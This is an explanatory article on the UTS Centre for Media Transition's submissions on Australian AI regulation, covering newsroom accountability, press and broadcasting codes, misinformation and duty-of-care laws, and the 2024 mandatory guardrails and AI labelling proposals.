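# The UTS Centre for Media Transition's submissions on Australian AI regulation

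## The centre and the rules that already govern Australian news

The Centre for Media Transition is a research unit at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) that studies journalism, digital platforms and media law. Since 2023 it has advised the Australian government on artificial intelligence, mostly as it affects news: how journalists use AI, how AI-generated falsehoods affect public information, and how publishers can pay for reporting when AI companies draw on their work. It gives this advice in submissions, which are written responses to public consultations by government, parliamentary committees or official inquiries. The submissions relate to three policy debates: a 2023 consultation on safe and responsible AI, a 2024 proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI, and a 2025 dispute over copyright and the training of AI models.

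Much of the centre's thinking starts from rules that predate ChatGPT. Australian broadcasters and newspapers are already subject to codes of practice on accuracy and fairness, and in 2023 the centre thought those codes could handle most of the risk from AI in newsrooms.

The UTS faculties of law and of arts and social sciences founded the centre in 2017. *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (Davis, Attard and Wilding, 2023), its submission to the first of these consultations, describes the centre's work as recommending law reform in the public interest and helping news organisations adapt to digital markets.

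All three authors came to the university from institutions they now write about, according to the Centre for Media Transition's *Who we are* page. Michael Davis, a research fellow with a doctorate in philosophy, worked at the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the federal regulator of broadcasting and telecommunications. He advised on online misinformation, impartiality in news and the News Media Bargaining Code, the 2021 law meant to make large platforms negotiate payment with news publishers. He now leads the centre's research on information integrity. Monica Attard, a co-director, spent about three decades at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), the national public broadcaster, where she was a Russia correspondent and later hosted the press-criticism programme *Media Watch*. She now researches regional media, advocacy journalism and the effect of generative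 AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or video) on public interest journalism. Derek Wilding, the other co-director, has worked on both sides of a system that regulates press and broadcasting separately. He ran the Australian Press Council, which hears complaints about newspapers, and managed broadcasting investigations at ACMA. The three know the codes from working in these institutions, but this also means they are judging their former employers when they judge the codes adequate.

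The Centre for Media Transition has several funders, some with a stake in the policies on which it advises. Its projects page lists research commissioned by ACMA and the competition regulator, the ACCC. The page also lists DIGI, an industry association for digital platforms, which commissioned the discussion paper behind Australia's voluntary code on disinformation, and the Facebook Journalism Project, which funded work on trust in news. The Australian Research Council and the Vincent Fairfax Family Foundation supported other projects. The documented funder of the centre's AI work is the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropic body. *Gen AI and Journalism* (Attard, Davis and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges the foundation's funding for its study of generative AI in Australian newsrooms. The study drew on interviews with 13 news editors and six product leads, and on a day-long workshop.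 Miguel D'Souza, one of the paper's four authors, now works as a trainer with the Google News Initiative. The centre used the study's findings in a submission of September 2025, so Minderoo indirectly funded some of its policy work. A Microsoft public affairs manager and a former ACMA chief executive sit on the centre's advisory board. None of this is evidence that a funder shaped a recommendation, and the funders' interests largely differ.

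### What a submission can do

Anyone may write a submission. Typically a department publishes a paper with questions and a closing date, collects the answers, puts the non-confidential ones online and reports what it heard. If ministers then decide to legislate, they may consult again on a draft bill, and a parliamentary committee may take evidence on the final one. The government does not have to adopt a submission or reply to it. Contributors get a more modest promise. On its 2023 consultation page, *New ACMA powers to combat misinformation and disinformation*, for example, the Department of Infrastructure said that submissions would inform any changes to the draft bill and that it would publish them.

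The Centre for Media Transition lists two written submissions on that bill, one on the draft in August 2023 and another to a Senate committee. It also lists an appearance by Attard and Davis before the committee on 11 October 2024, where they discussed weaknesses in the bill's scope. The government abandoned the bill in November 2024.

The centre's influence is easier to trace where others cite its work. A report on media diversity in December 2021 referred to a submission the centre had made a year earlier. A parliamentary committee on regional newspapers went further and recommended that ACMA be able to apply factors from a research paper on news diversity and localism. ACMA had commissioned the centre to write that paper, so the idea reached the committee's recommendations through paid research as well as the consultation.

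The centre was one of many contributors to the 2023 AI consultation. According to the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024), the consultation ran from 1 June to 4 August 2023, and about a fifth of the submissions came from individuals. (The centre's submission is dated 8 August.) Officials summarised the rest largely by type of group. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups more often wanted new laws or a dedicated AI Act. A summary of this kind can easily leave out an individual argument, particularly one that differs from the general view of its group.

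DP-REG (2023), a forum of four regulators that includes ACMA, also made a joint submission on what AI meant for each member's existing powers. The Human Technology Institute, which is at the same university as the centre, made a separate submission, *HTI Submission to the DISR Discussion Paper*, and its positions are not the centre's.

### The June 2023 discussion paper

The federal Department of Industry, Science and Resources opened that consultation with a 42-page discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. Its stated purpose was to find gaps in Australia's existing arrangements and consider ways to fill them. The department used "governance" to include voluntary measures as well as law.

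The paper ended with 20 questions, which the law firm Cornwalls reproduces in full in *Mind the Gap*. The department asked which risks existing regulation failed to cover, where transparency mattered most and whether to make it compulsory, and whether Australia should ban some uses outright. Seven of the questions concerned a "risk-based approach", meaning obligations that grow with the potential harm. The last of these was whether such an approach should be voluntary or mandatory, and whether it should apply to AI developers, deployers or both.

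The department set out its regulatory options on a scale from voluntary to binding. *An AI balancing act* (Mellis and Thomas, 2023), a commentary from the law firm MinterEllison, goes through them one by one. The most binding options were new AI legislation, amendments to existing law and outright bans. Softer options included technical standards, advisory bodies, public education and "regulatory sandboxes", where firms can experiment under controlled conditions. Two forms of industry rule-making fell in between. Under self-regulation, an industry writes and enforces its own rules, which makes them quick to draft and easy to change. Under co-regulation, the industry still writes the code, but under legislation that can attach remedies and penalties to it.

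A draft scheme sorted AI uses into three tiers. Low-risk uses, such as spam filters and general chatbots, were those with limited, reversible or brief effects. Medium-risk uses, such as software for assessing loans or job applicants, had effects that were ongoing and hard to reverse. Uses in the top tier, such as surgical robots and self-driving cars, had effects that were "systemic, irreversible or perpetual". Depending on the tier, an organisation might have to assess the impact of its system, notify users, ensure a human could intervene, explain how the system worked, train staff or monitor results.

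The department offered less on media. According to Gizmodo Australia's *Your 5-Minute Explainer on the Challenges (and Solutions)* (2023), the harmful uses listed in the department's paper included misinformation, disinformation and deepfakes made "to influence democratic processes or cause other deceit". Gizmodo Australia also wrongly reported that ACMA had received legal powers against misinformation in January 2023. The communications minister had only announced an intention to legislate, and a year later the government still described the laws as under development.

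None of the 20 questions mentions news, journalism or misinformation, so anyone writing about newsrooms had to raise the subject under the general questions on regulatory gaps, transparency and responsibility. News is also hard to place in the three tiers. A reporter who drafts copy with a general chatbot is using a tool from the lowest tier, but errors repeated across many outlets could plausibly count as "systemic", which is what defines the highest tier.

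### Codes for broadcasters, codes for publishers

Self-regulation and co-regulation were options for regulating AI in 2023. Both had already governed Australian news for decades. Which one applies depends on the medium.

Broadcasting is co-regulatory. Industry bodies for commercial and community stations write codes of practice, and ACMA registers them and can act on breaches. The ABC and SBS, the two national public broadcasters, write their own codes, and ACMA can investigate complaints under those too. ACMA (2019) cautions that the accuracy provisions differ from code to code, so a broadcaster's exact duty depends on the wording of its code. Standard 2.2 of the ABC code, for instance, forbids presenting factual content in a way that would materially mislead the audience. A report breaches this standard only if the misleading effect is material. ACMA found no breach when a viewer complained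 that a 2022 election report had misrepresented a candidate's tweet by focusing on one part of it.

Newspapers, magazines and their websites have no equivalent regulator. Most of them belong to the Australian Press Council, a self-regulatory body. The council's first General Principle, which it applies in its adjudications, requires publications to take reasonable steps to ensure that factual material is accurate and not misleading. Membership is voluntary, but according to the council's *What can be complained about*, members, unlike non-members, are legally obliged to cooperate with the council and publish its adjudications.

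The one major newspaper outside the council is *The West Australian*. According to Wikipedia's article *Australian Press Council*, the paper's publisher, Seven West Media, left in 2012, saying it was unwilling to fund a substantially strengthened council, and set up its own complaints body, the Independent Media Council. The same article records an older criticism of the Press Council, that it is a "toothless tiger" because the publishers it judges also pay for it. Seven West's exit suggests that this is difficult to fix because a publisher that dislikes a stronger regulator can leave.

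Both systems act only after a story has been published or broadcast, usually in response to a complaint. ACMA may also investigate a broadcast on its own initiative, and the Press Council may look into how publications have covered an issue more generally.

### One inaccurate story, two routes

In August 2024 the ABC's current affairs programme *Four Corners* broadcast "Water Grab", an episode about water use in the Northern Territory. It conveyed that a cattle station had illegally used fire to clear land for cotton. A viewer who knows the station might want to challenge that claim, as might a reader if the same claim had appeared in a newspaper.

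The viewer would normally complain to the broadcaster first. For commercial television, the industry body Free TV Australia tells viewers that they may go to ACMA if a station has not replied within 60 days or has replied inadequately, and that ACMA will need copies of the correspondence. ACMA assesses each complaint and investigates only some of them. The assessment can take a few weeks, according to ACMA's *Complain about other broadcaster obligations*. Investigations took an average of 5.2 months in the year to March 2026, according to its *Action on content complaints and investigations* (2026). That average covers only the investigation, not the time a complaint spends with the broadcaster.

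ACMA investigated "Water Grab" and found that it breached the ABC code on both accuracy and impartiality. Beef Central's *Four Corners breached accuracy, impartiality requirements over NT land clearing story* (2026) reported that the ABC lacked sufficient evidence for the claim about the fire and had not made reasonable efforts to verify it. By then, more than 19 months had passed since the broadcast.

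The consequences were mild. ACMA's next quarterly record lists remedial steps the ABC agreed to, and no fine. ACMA has no power to fine the ABC over its code; it can recommend action and, if the ABC ignores the recommendation, report to the minister. It can also add a condition to a commercial station's licence, and breaching that condition can bring penalties. Even with commercial stations, much enforcement looks like staff training. In the same quarter, ACMA recorded that Prime Television (Victoria), which had breached the election advertising blackout, had retrained its staff and reported back within 14 days.

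If a newspaper had printed the claim, the complainant would have had 30 days from publication to write to the Press Council, without having to approach the paper first. The station's owner could have brought what the council calls a primary complaint, because readers could identify the owner from the story. A complaint from a reader with no connection to the story would have been "secondary". The council has extra grounds for setting aside secondary complaints, and the reader cannot ask for a review if it does.

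Council staff handle the first stage, and the Australian Press Council's *The Council's role* says the great majority of cases end there. Staff may drop a complaint because a breach seems unlikely or not serious enough, or because pursuing it would take disproportionate resources. They may also broker a remedy, such as a correction, a change to the online version or a published reply from the station. If that fails and the matter is serious enough, staff summarise the issues for both sides to answer, and the case can go to an adjudication panel with equal numbers of public and industry members. Lawyers are not normally involved.

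The panel decides whether the paper breached the council's standards. If it did, the paper must publish the decision on the date and in the position the council sets. The panel may call for an apology or a retraction but cannot require one, and it cannot award compensation or impose a fine. *The West Australian* could choose whether to publish a decision against it, and a complainant would do better to try that newspaper's own complaints body.

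Adjudication is also slow. The Australian Press Council's *New Adjudication* list includes a September 2023 decision on an article published in *The Australian* almost 27 months earlier, in June 2021, and an August 2023 decision on an article almost a year old. So for an ordinary factual error, the fastest remedy on the press side is usually a correction that the paper agrees to at the first stage. Formal findings on either route arrive long after most of the audience has lost interest, and are mainly useful as guidance for editors on how the rule applies to future stories.

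### The consultations by date

Five rounds of consultation bear on AI and news:

- June to August 2023: the department's discussion paper *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. The centre's submission is dated 8 August 2023.
- September 2024: the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* proposals paper on mandatory guardrails. The centre's published list of submissions includes no response to it.
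- 2025: the Productivity Commission's interim report *Harnessing Data and Digital Technology*. The centre responded on 15 September 2025.
- November to December 2025: Treasury's consultation paper on the News Bargaining Incentive, a proposed levy on large platforms. The centre responded on 19 December 2025.
- May 2026: draft legislation for that levy, and a separate paper on distributing the proceeds. The centre responded to both the same month.

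## The 2023 submission: who should answer for AI in news

The Centre for Media Transition answered the department's discussion paper with a 12-page submission on a subject the department had barely raised. Most discussion of AI and misinformation at the time was about how much bad material AI could put online. Davis and colleagues thought this neglected how AI might affect the production of good material, which in Australia comes mainly from news businesses. AI may save a newsroom enough money to keep reporting if it is used well, but careless use may lead the newsroom to publish errors under a trusted name. The public has an interest in both outcomes, so the centre treated weighing the risks and benefits as a question for public policy as well as for each publisher.

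### Newsrooms in mid-2023

The centre's evidence dates from less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. Its main Australian example was News Corp, whose executive chair, Michael Miller, had told an industry congress in Taipei that a team of four used generative AI to produce about 3,000 stories a week on weather, fuel prices and traffic. In a 40-hour week, that gives each person about three minutes per story, which leaves little time for checking. In Germany, the tabloid *Bild* was cutting 200 editorial jobs and had cited the opportunities of AI. The ABC was still evaluating how to use it.

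The centre cited a 2023 survey by the World Association of News Publishers, which found that half of newsrooms were using generative AI, though fewer than 15% of journalists used it every week. Summarising was the most common use (54%), followed by research (44%) and writing articles (32%). Although 85% of respondents worried about inaccuracy and the quality of news, only 20% of newsrooms had guidelines on AI. The survey was international, so the 20% figure does not measure Australian practice. Davis and colleagues acknowledged that the extent of AI use in Australian newsrooms still needed research, and the centre had begun its own study.

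They also doubted that automating routine work was as harmless as it looked. Junior reporters have traditionally learned the job on weather, traffic and fuel prices before moving to harder stories. A publisher that automates this work saves money immediately, but may later have fewer reporters trained to investigate.

### Risks inside and outside the newsroom

Davis and colleagues sorted the risks into three groups. One group, risks to editorial practice, comes from using the tools. An AI system may produce errors, and a journalist who cannot tell where its information came from will struggle to verify it or may unknowingly plagiarise. Biased training data may make coverage less impartial. Personal information in the training data or in a journalist's prompt may lead to defamation or a breach of privacy. A newsroom that relies on a proprietary model may also lose some control over its editorial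 decisions.

Risks to the industry are mostly commercial. Publishers may cut staff, or lose readers to search engines that use AI to answer questions on their own pages. "Content farms", which produce cheap copy in bulk for advertising revenue, may multiply. Journalists who remain may spend more of their time checking machine output for low pay. Small newsrooms are in a particularly weak position because the company that sells them a tool may also set its terms of use and supply the framework for managing its risks.

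The remaining group covers the information environment, or everything the public reads and hears about public affairs. The centre listed fake and low-quality news, further loss of trust, and narrower coverage as outlets use AI to spot the same trends and copy one another.

The list came from preliminary research and did not rank the risks or estimate how likely each one was. The grouping still matters for regulation because journalism codes deal mainly with the editorial risks. A code can require a newspaper to check an AI-written story, but it cannot stop readers from getting their news from a search engine's summary, and it does not bind an anonymous website that fabricates stories. The centre therefore needed other parties to answer for many of the other risks.

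### Accountability along the value chain

Davis and colleagues centred their proposals on accountability, which they wanted to spread along the AI value chain, the series of businesses an AI system passes through from developer and vendor to the organisation that uses it. They reasoned that a newsroom can manage a risk only if it can see it, and that developers hold much of the relevant information, such as what data a model learned from and where it tends to fail. In their view, newsrooms should control the risks that are visible and predictable, and use AI cautiously where risks are not. Developers and vendors should be accountable for making the risks visible.

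The centre did not expect complete transparency because it thought AI was already too widespread for anyone to identify every piece of AI-generated material. It therefore supported the department's risk-based approach. It suggested building on the measures the department had outlined, such as impact assessments and human oversight, and adapting them to each point in the chain.

Beyond disclosure, the centre proposed that developers and vendors certify their tools against independent standards before release. The standards would aim to reduce the risk that a tool spreads misinformation, relies on biased data or otherwise pollutes the information environment. They would also cover tools customised for newsrooms. It is unclear how firmly the centre held this position. The submission's summary says that developers "could be required" to certify, but three days later Davis (2023) wrote in a newsletter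 article that they "should be required" to do so.

Davis and colleagues left the hardest details of the proposal open: who would write the standards, whether developers could assess themselves, and what would happen if a tool failed. Certifying a language model is also harder than certifying an appliance with one function. The same model may summarise a council report correctly and then invent a quotation in the next task, so a certificate could show at most that the developer had tested for known faults and kept them below an agreed rate.

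News organisations would write AI-specific guidelines, check AI output under human oversight and make sure journalists understood the tools they were using. Industry bodies would review their codes regularly. Digital platforms would set up safeguards against AI-assisted manipulation, hold their users to account and promote good information.

### A wrong fuel price

To see how this division would work, suppose a regional newspaper's website publishes an automated story saying that the cheapest unleaded petrol in town is 169.9 cents a litre at a named service station. The real price is 196.9 cents. The newspaper bought the writing tool from a vendor, which built it on a large developer's language model. The price feed was correct, but the tool swapped two digits. Drivers cross town for the reported price, and someone shares the story in a local Facebook group.

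The newspaper is responsible for the story, whatever caused the error. It has to correct the error, and a reader can complain to the Press Council if it does not. The Press Council's accuracy principle requires newspapers to take "reasonable steps", so the newspaper would also have to defend its process. Automatically comparing each published price with the feed would have easily caught this mistake. A newspaper that published hundreds of such stories without any check would have a weak defence.

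The vendor's responsibility depends on what it knew and told its customer. If testing had shown that the tool sometimes swapped digits and the vendor hadn't told the newspaper, the vendor would have failed to meet its responsibility. If it had warned the newspaper, which then published without checking, the newspaper would bear most of the responsibility. The developer of the underlying model would owe the vendor similar disclosure. Under the certification proposal, both companies would also have had to test for such faults before selling their products.

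Facebook bears little responsibility here, because a resident shared an honest mistake. It would bear more if a network of fake local news sites used AI to produce false stories and Facebook's algorithm kept recommending them.

In 2023 a complaints body covered only the newspaper's part of this arrangement. Readers had no equivalent place to complain about the vendor, and the newspaper's own remedy against the vendor would probably have depended on their contract. Davis and colleagues asked the government to use the next stage of the consultation to evaluate ways of enforcing accountability along the chain.

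### The case against new press regulation

The centre wanted no new regulator or statute for journalism itself. It judged that the risks were "not so great or different in kind" that existing self-regulation and co-regulation could not largely manage them. Every Australian journalism code requires accuracy and the correction of errors, and those duties apply whether a person or a machine wrote the story.

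Davis and colleagues named one probable gap in the codes, the lack of any duty to tell audiences about AI-generated content. Commercial radio has since begun to fill it, and Digital Policy Alert's *Australian Communications and Media Authority adopted Commercial Radio Code of Practice* records new rules on disclosing AI use, registered in February 2026. Davis and colleagues were also unsure how well the codes would handle biased output or AI-generated images that misrepresent a group. They argued that the industry bodies and ACMA could repair the codes without Parliament. They considered this essential to press freedom, and said that more regulation would need strong evidence of "a high risk of severe harm".

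That is a demanding test, and the existing system is poorly suited to producing the evidence. It relies mostly on complaints, and few people will complain about a wrong petrol price. If one in 200 of News Corp's automated stories contained a mistake (an invented rate, for illustration), the company would publish 15 wrong stories a week, and the Press Council might never hear of any of them. The centre's test would still rule out new regulation because none of the mistakes would cause severe harm, but the lack of complaints would not show that the system was working.

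The centre's newsletter later took a much harsher view of the same schemes. Writing about privacy in September 2024, Sacha Molitorisz, a senior lecturer in law at UTS, said in *Good policy, questionable character* that the schemes were "inconsistent and inadequate" and left Australian news media "shockingly unaccountable". Journalism is exempt from the Privacy Act, and the government planned to exempt it from a new right to sue over serious invasions of privacy. The justification was that ACMA and the Press Council already held journalists to professional standards. Molitorisz, who was not an author of the 2023 submission, thought they did not do so well enough, and said this was something "we've previously argued".

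Davis and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection. They conceded that a complaints system, particularly the press's wholly self-regulatory one, might not be the strongest protection against careless or unethical journalism, but they replied that this weakness applied to journalism generally and not specifically to AI.

The reply works as an argument against a special law on AI in newsrooms. If the Press Council is too weak to deal with AI errors, it is also too weak to deal with human ones, and a law covering only AI errors would leave the human ones unaddressed. The reply gives less support to the claim that existing schemes are likely to prove adequate. A scheme that deals badly with inaccuracy in general will deal badly with inaccuracy from AI, and AI can increase the number of stories it has to cover. The two positions conflict directly on privacy, because the centre's own list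 of risks includes privacy breaches through AI, and the exemption leaves complainants more dependent on the schemes that Molitorisz criticised.

Other work from the centre suggests a way to hold both views. Davis had called the frameworks "generally accepted, if imperfect" in his 2023 article. Attard, Davis and colleagues (2024) argued in their submission, *Inquiry into the Communications Legislation Amendment (Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation Bill) 2024*, that any news service receiving a legal exemption should belong to an independent standards and complaints scheme rather than rely on an internal code. According to a UTS newsletter summary (2026), Wilding similarly argued that public support for news should come with a greater commitment to media standards. In each case, publishers would accept stronger standards in return for a benefit, and the state would not write the rules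 of journalism. That could strengthen the schemes without the direct press regulation the centre opposed in 2023, although a publisher that wanted none of the benefits could still stay outside them.

### From misinformation law to a duty of care

Of the centre's 2023 recommendations, the one on platforms stayed relevant the longest. It urged the government to consider AI together with misinformation and platform regulation, because a "narrow or piecemeal approach" was unlikely to work. The government was then consulting on its draft misinformation bill, under which platforms would submit a code of practice to ACMA. Wilding (2023) noted that the debate centred on whether this gave a government regulator a say over truth. He thought the bill did not go that far but could put more distance between ACMA and decisions about specific content.

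The centre wanted to regulate platforms' systems rather than individual posts. In November, Davis (2023) proposed limiting ACMA to assessing platforms' systems and processes, and having an independent body examine their decisions to remove content. Clause 67 of the revised 2024 bill adopted part of this approach by denying ACMA any power over particular posts or accounts. Attard and colleagues welcomed the clause and argued that it largely removed the need for the bill's other limits, which restricted it to seriously harmful falsehoods and excluded professional news. They pointed to YouTube's 2021 suspension of Sky News Australia for breaking the platform's rules on medical misinformation. Under the bill, ACMA could not even have required YouTube to give Sky a way to complain.

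Attard and colleagues did not discuss AI in that submission. Their approach would still have covered it, because a regulator examining how a recommendation system treats falsehoods does not need to know whether a person or a machine wrote them.

After the government abandoned the bill in November 2024, the only remaining Australian instrument directed at misinformation was a voluntary industry code. The industry association DIGI administers the code, and its signatories include Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok (DIGI, 2025). The code has had some effect. X lost its signatory status after DIGI's independent panel upheld a complaint that X had not implemented the required measures, but it faced no further sanction under the code.

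DIGI opened a review of the code in September 2025 by asking whether to remove misinformation from it. The code would then cover only disinformation, meaning deliberately spread falsehoods. The change would matter for AI-generated news because a reader who believes and repeats a chatbot's invented fact does not intend to deceive anyone. The centre opposed the change. UTS (2025) reported that November that the centre's submission argued that platforms will act against some misinformation anyway, and that common standards should govern how they do it. The centre also asked for better metrics, more access for researchers and a way for users to pursue reports that a platform has not resolved.

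By then the government had moved to a different kind of law, a duty of care. Under this duty, a regulator asks whether a company took reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm from its service, including its algorithms. The regulator does not have to decide whether a given post is true. The centre had supported such a duty, along with an ombuds scheme for complaints about platforms, in its June 2024 submission to a review of the Online Safety Act. The government announced the duty of care policy that November and published a draft bill on 8 September 2026.

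The draft disappointed Davis, who wrote in an article for UTS (2026) that it defined a safe online environment for adults as protection from listed kinds of seriously harmful material and conduct, such as sexual violence, harassment and encouragement of suicide. He expected platforms to respond mainly by taking content down, which a focus on systems was meant to avoid. He also saw little sign that the duty would extend to risks to democracy, elections or media freedom, which are central to the European Union's Digital Services Act. The government introduced a revised bill on 15 October. The Centre for Media Transition responded on 30 October with three recommendations for making the bill more effective and avoiding negative impacts.

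Parliament passed the bill on 25 November 2026. *Australia passes online safety law* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by the American network ABC News, reports votes of 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives and 36 to 23 in the Senate. The government needed the Greens' support in the Senate, and its deal with them raised the maximum penalty from A$109 million to 5% of a company's global revenue. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election.

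The new law gives the centre part of what it had sought. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports that the law introduces external dispute resolution, which resembles the centre's ombuds proposal, and lets users sue platforms directly, a right the Greens negotiated. The law also covers AI chatbots, so some AI companies now have a legal duty concerning harm to users. But the harms Smalley describes in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (2026) are threats of violence and rape and, for users under 18, pornography, suicide and eating disorders, which is close to the list Davis criticised in the draft. A false AI-written story about an election would probably still fall under DIGI's voluntary code.

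### The interim response of January 2024

The government's first reply to the AI consultation came on 17 January 2024, and parts of it resemble the centre's proposals. iTnews' *Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI* quotes the government as saying that future guardrails might include some form of certification, and would set out more clearly what organisations are responsible for when they build, deploy or rely on AI. These responsibilities are close to the centre's value chain. The government also chose the risk-based approach the centre had supported.

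The resemblance is poor evidence of influence, because the Department of Industry, Science and Resources received more than 500 submissions and the idea of accountability along the value chain did not originate with the centre. Davis and colleagues had supported it by quoting a report by the Human Technology Institute, which also contributed to the consultation.

The government's plan was also narrower where it mattered most to news. The centre had wanted developers to certify AI tools generally before release, but the government reserved its testing, transparency and accountability measures for high-risk settings and wanted low-risk uses to continue "largely unimpeded". A tool that writes fuel-price stories would almost certainly count as low-risk, so its vendor would have nothing to certify. The government did not settle which uses would count as high-risk. According to Herbert Smith Freehills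 Kramer (2024), it promised to consult on guardrails for those uses and, in the meantime, to develop a voluntary safety standard and consider voluntary labelling of AI-generated material.

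## The 2024 guardrails proposal and the labelling of AI-generated content

The government opened its promised consultation in September 2024, with a proposals paper and 16 questions. By then the Department of Industry, Science and Resources had concluded that voluntary commitments from companies would not prevent harm in high-risk settings. It proposed ten binding duties, which it called mandatory guardrails, for organisations that build or use AI in those settings. The sixth matters most for news because it would have required organisations to make AI-generated content identifiable. A year earlier, the centre had found no such duty in the journalism codes.

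The Centre for Media Transition's list of submissions does not include a response to the 2024 guardrails proposal. The Centre's position on labelling comes from its 2023 submission and its later research in newsrooms, neither of which was a reply to the proposal.

### What counted as high-risk

Under the department's proposal, an AI system could be high-risk because of how people would use it. The organisation would make that judgement itself, by considering the risk of harm to:

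- a person's human rights
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position, including through defamation, or something of similar significance
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law.

It would then weigh how severe and widespread the harm might be. Software that decides whether a job applicant is suitable would be high-risk, since it affects access to work and may discriminate. Software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not. The same technology could be high-risk in one use but not in another. Unlocking a phone with facial recognition is not necessarily high-risk, but using it to decide who receives a government service might be.

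The department also asked whether a fixed list of high-risk uses, like those in the European Union's AI Act and a Canadian bill, would be clearer. With a list, businesses can tell whether their use counts as high-risk, but the list can include harmless uses and omit new ones. News production was on neither list, but the Canadian one included the use of AI to moderate or rank content on search engines and social media, which is closer to the centre's long-standing concern with how platforms distribute information.

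The department treated general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, separately. It defined them as models that people can use, or adapt for use, for a variety of purposes. Their developers cannot foresee every use, so an assessment based on intended use would miss some of the risk. The department therefore proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models. It was not fully settled on this, since elsewhere in the paper it described the category as covering only "advanced, highly-capable" models and asked whether the test should be the principles, the computing power involved or the advice of a scientific panel.

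### The ten guardrails

An organisation developing or deploying high-risk AI would have to:

1. publish an accountability process that sets out who is responsible for compliance
2. identify and reduce risks
3. secure its systems and check the quality and origin of its data
4. test models before release and monitor them afterwards
5. make sure people can oversee the system and intervene
6. tell people about AI decisions, AI interactions and AI-generated content
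7. let affected people challenge the system's use or results
8. share information about data, models and risks with other organisations in the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders can check
10. assess its compliance and certify it.

The department divided most of these duties between developers, who build or adapt AI, and deployers, who supply or use it to provide a product or service. Under guardrail 8, for example, a developer would explain a model's limitations to the deployer, and the deployer would report serious failures back. This closely resembles the shared accountability the centre had proposed in 2023. Guardrail 10 also resembles the centre's certification idea, and neither specified who should do the assessing. The department said the developer, a third party or a government body could do it.

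### Guardrail 6 in detail

Guardrail 6 combined three duties. An organisation would have to tell people when it used AI to make or inform decisions relevant to them, and when they were dealing directly with an AI system, such as a customer-service chatbot. It would also have to use its "best efforts" to ensure that people could detect AI-generated or AI-manipulated text, images, audio and video.

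The department chose a "best efforts" duty because labelling technology was unreliable. Developers would build in ways to label content wherever technically feasible, and deployers would apply the labels using methods such as watermarking. Each organisation would judge which available method was best, with reference to relevant standards. This would let the duty become stricter as the tools improved, but it would make a breach hard to prove.

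The department defined a label as a visible warning, and a watermark as information embedded in a file that people may or may not be able to perceive. A publisher could therefore use a watermark that makes an image detectable by software but that readers cannot perceive. The guardrail's general instruction to inform people clearly and accessibly suggests a visible notice, but the specific duty on content does not plainly require one.

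The department's main example of a labelling system was Content Credentials, from the industry coalition C2PA. A file's creator attaches a record of who made it, how, and whether AI was involved. Viewers click an icon to read the record, and a hidden watermark can link back to it if someone removes it. The department saw an advantage over detection software, which usually finds fakes after they have spread. A record can help a newspaper show that its photograph is genuine, but because the system is voluntary, a missing record is little evidence that a photograph is fake.

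### Would it have covered an AI-written news story?

A publisher that uses an AI tool to write stories fits the department's definition of a deployer, but it is less clear whether the guardrails would apply to it.

Under the use-based test, whether a newsroom tool counted as high-risk would depend on the stories it produced. An automated report on petrol prices could hardly cause severe harm. A tool that writes court reports could name a witness as the accused, and the department listed defamation among the harms. Election coverage is less clear. The department's summary of overseas lists included "any system which can influence the voting behaviour of individuals", which, read literally, would cover a tool that summarises candidates' policies. The European wording covers only systems *intended* to influence votes. A newsroom could therefore have needed to assess its court, election and petrol-price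 tools separately, even if all three ran on the same model.

The rule for general-purpose models could have made those distinctions irrelevant. Most tools that write fluent stories on any subject depend on such a model, and its developer would have had to make labelling possible. The department did not make clear whether a newsroom using the model for a low-risk task would then have had to apply the label. It noted that the European and Canadian versions of guardrail 6 covered low-risk systems too, but did not say that Australia's would. The petrol story would have needed a label if the duty extended to newsrooms, but if it applied only to developers, the publisher could have left the labelling function switched off.

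The department set no threshold for how much AI involvement makes a story "AI-generated". If a reporter asks a chatbot to summarise a long document, checks the summary and then writes the article unaided, the duty to mark content would probably not apply, because the published words are the reporter's. It is unclear whether the duty would apply if the reporter instead edited an AI-written draft.

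### Would it have covered a political deepfake?

The department plainly considered political deepfakes dangerous. It described a fake audio recording, circulated two days before an election in Slovakia, in which a party leader seemed to discuss compromising the vote. It also cited a US robocall that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and urged people not to vote in a primary. Both examples fit the principle on harm to society.

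It is hard to identify who would have the duty. Suppose an anonymous person makes a similar recording of an Australian candidate and posts it on social media. The guardrails would not apply to end users, and the person is probably not a deployer, because a deployer uses AI "to provide a product or service". A consultancy that made the recording for a paying campaign would be easier to classify as a deployer. Hosting the recording would not by itself make the platform responsible for labelling it.

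If the developer of the voice tool had built in a durable watermark, a platform or journalist might be able to identify the fake quickly. But the person making the fake could choose a tool without a watermark, or modify an openly released model. The department had not decided how to treat open models and asked for advice. The proposal would therefore have worked better against careless or commercial users of mainstream tools than against the people most determined to deceive voters.

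### Three ways to make the guardrails law

The department set out three options for legislating the guardrails. Under the first, each part of government would write them into the laws it already administered. This would disrupt existing regulation least, but it could be slow and produce inconsistent rules. Under the second, Parliament would pass a framework law with common definitions and duties. These would take effect only when other laws referred to them, and existing regulators would enforce them. Under the third, Parliament would pass a separate AI Act with its own enforceable duties and an independent regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers.

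The choice would have mattered a great deal for news because the first two options depended on the scope of existing laws. Broadcasting has a statute and a regulator, so ACMA could have applied the guardrails to television and radio. Newspapers and news websites have neither, and it is hard to see which existing law would have imposed the labelling duty on them. An AI Act could have applied to them directly, but it would also have given a government regulator some say over how newspapers present their work. The centre had argued in 2023 that regulation of that kind needed strong evidence of severe harm.

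ACMA supported the framework law in its October 2024 submission. It argued that a single AI regulator would lack detailed knowledge of each industry and that a law written for one technology would be hard to keep up to date. It also told the department that using AI to undermine information integrity in Australia was a high-risk use. Like the centre, it pointed to the existing accuracy and impartiality rules for news. It noted that newsrooms' own policies might require openness about AI, but did not ask for a labelling duty.

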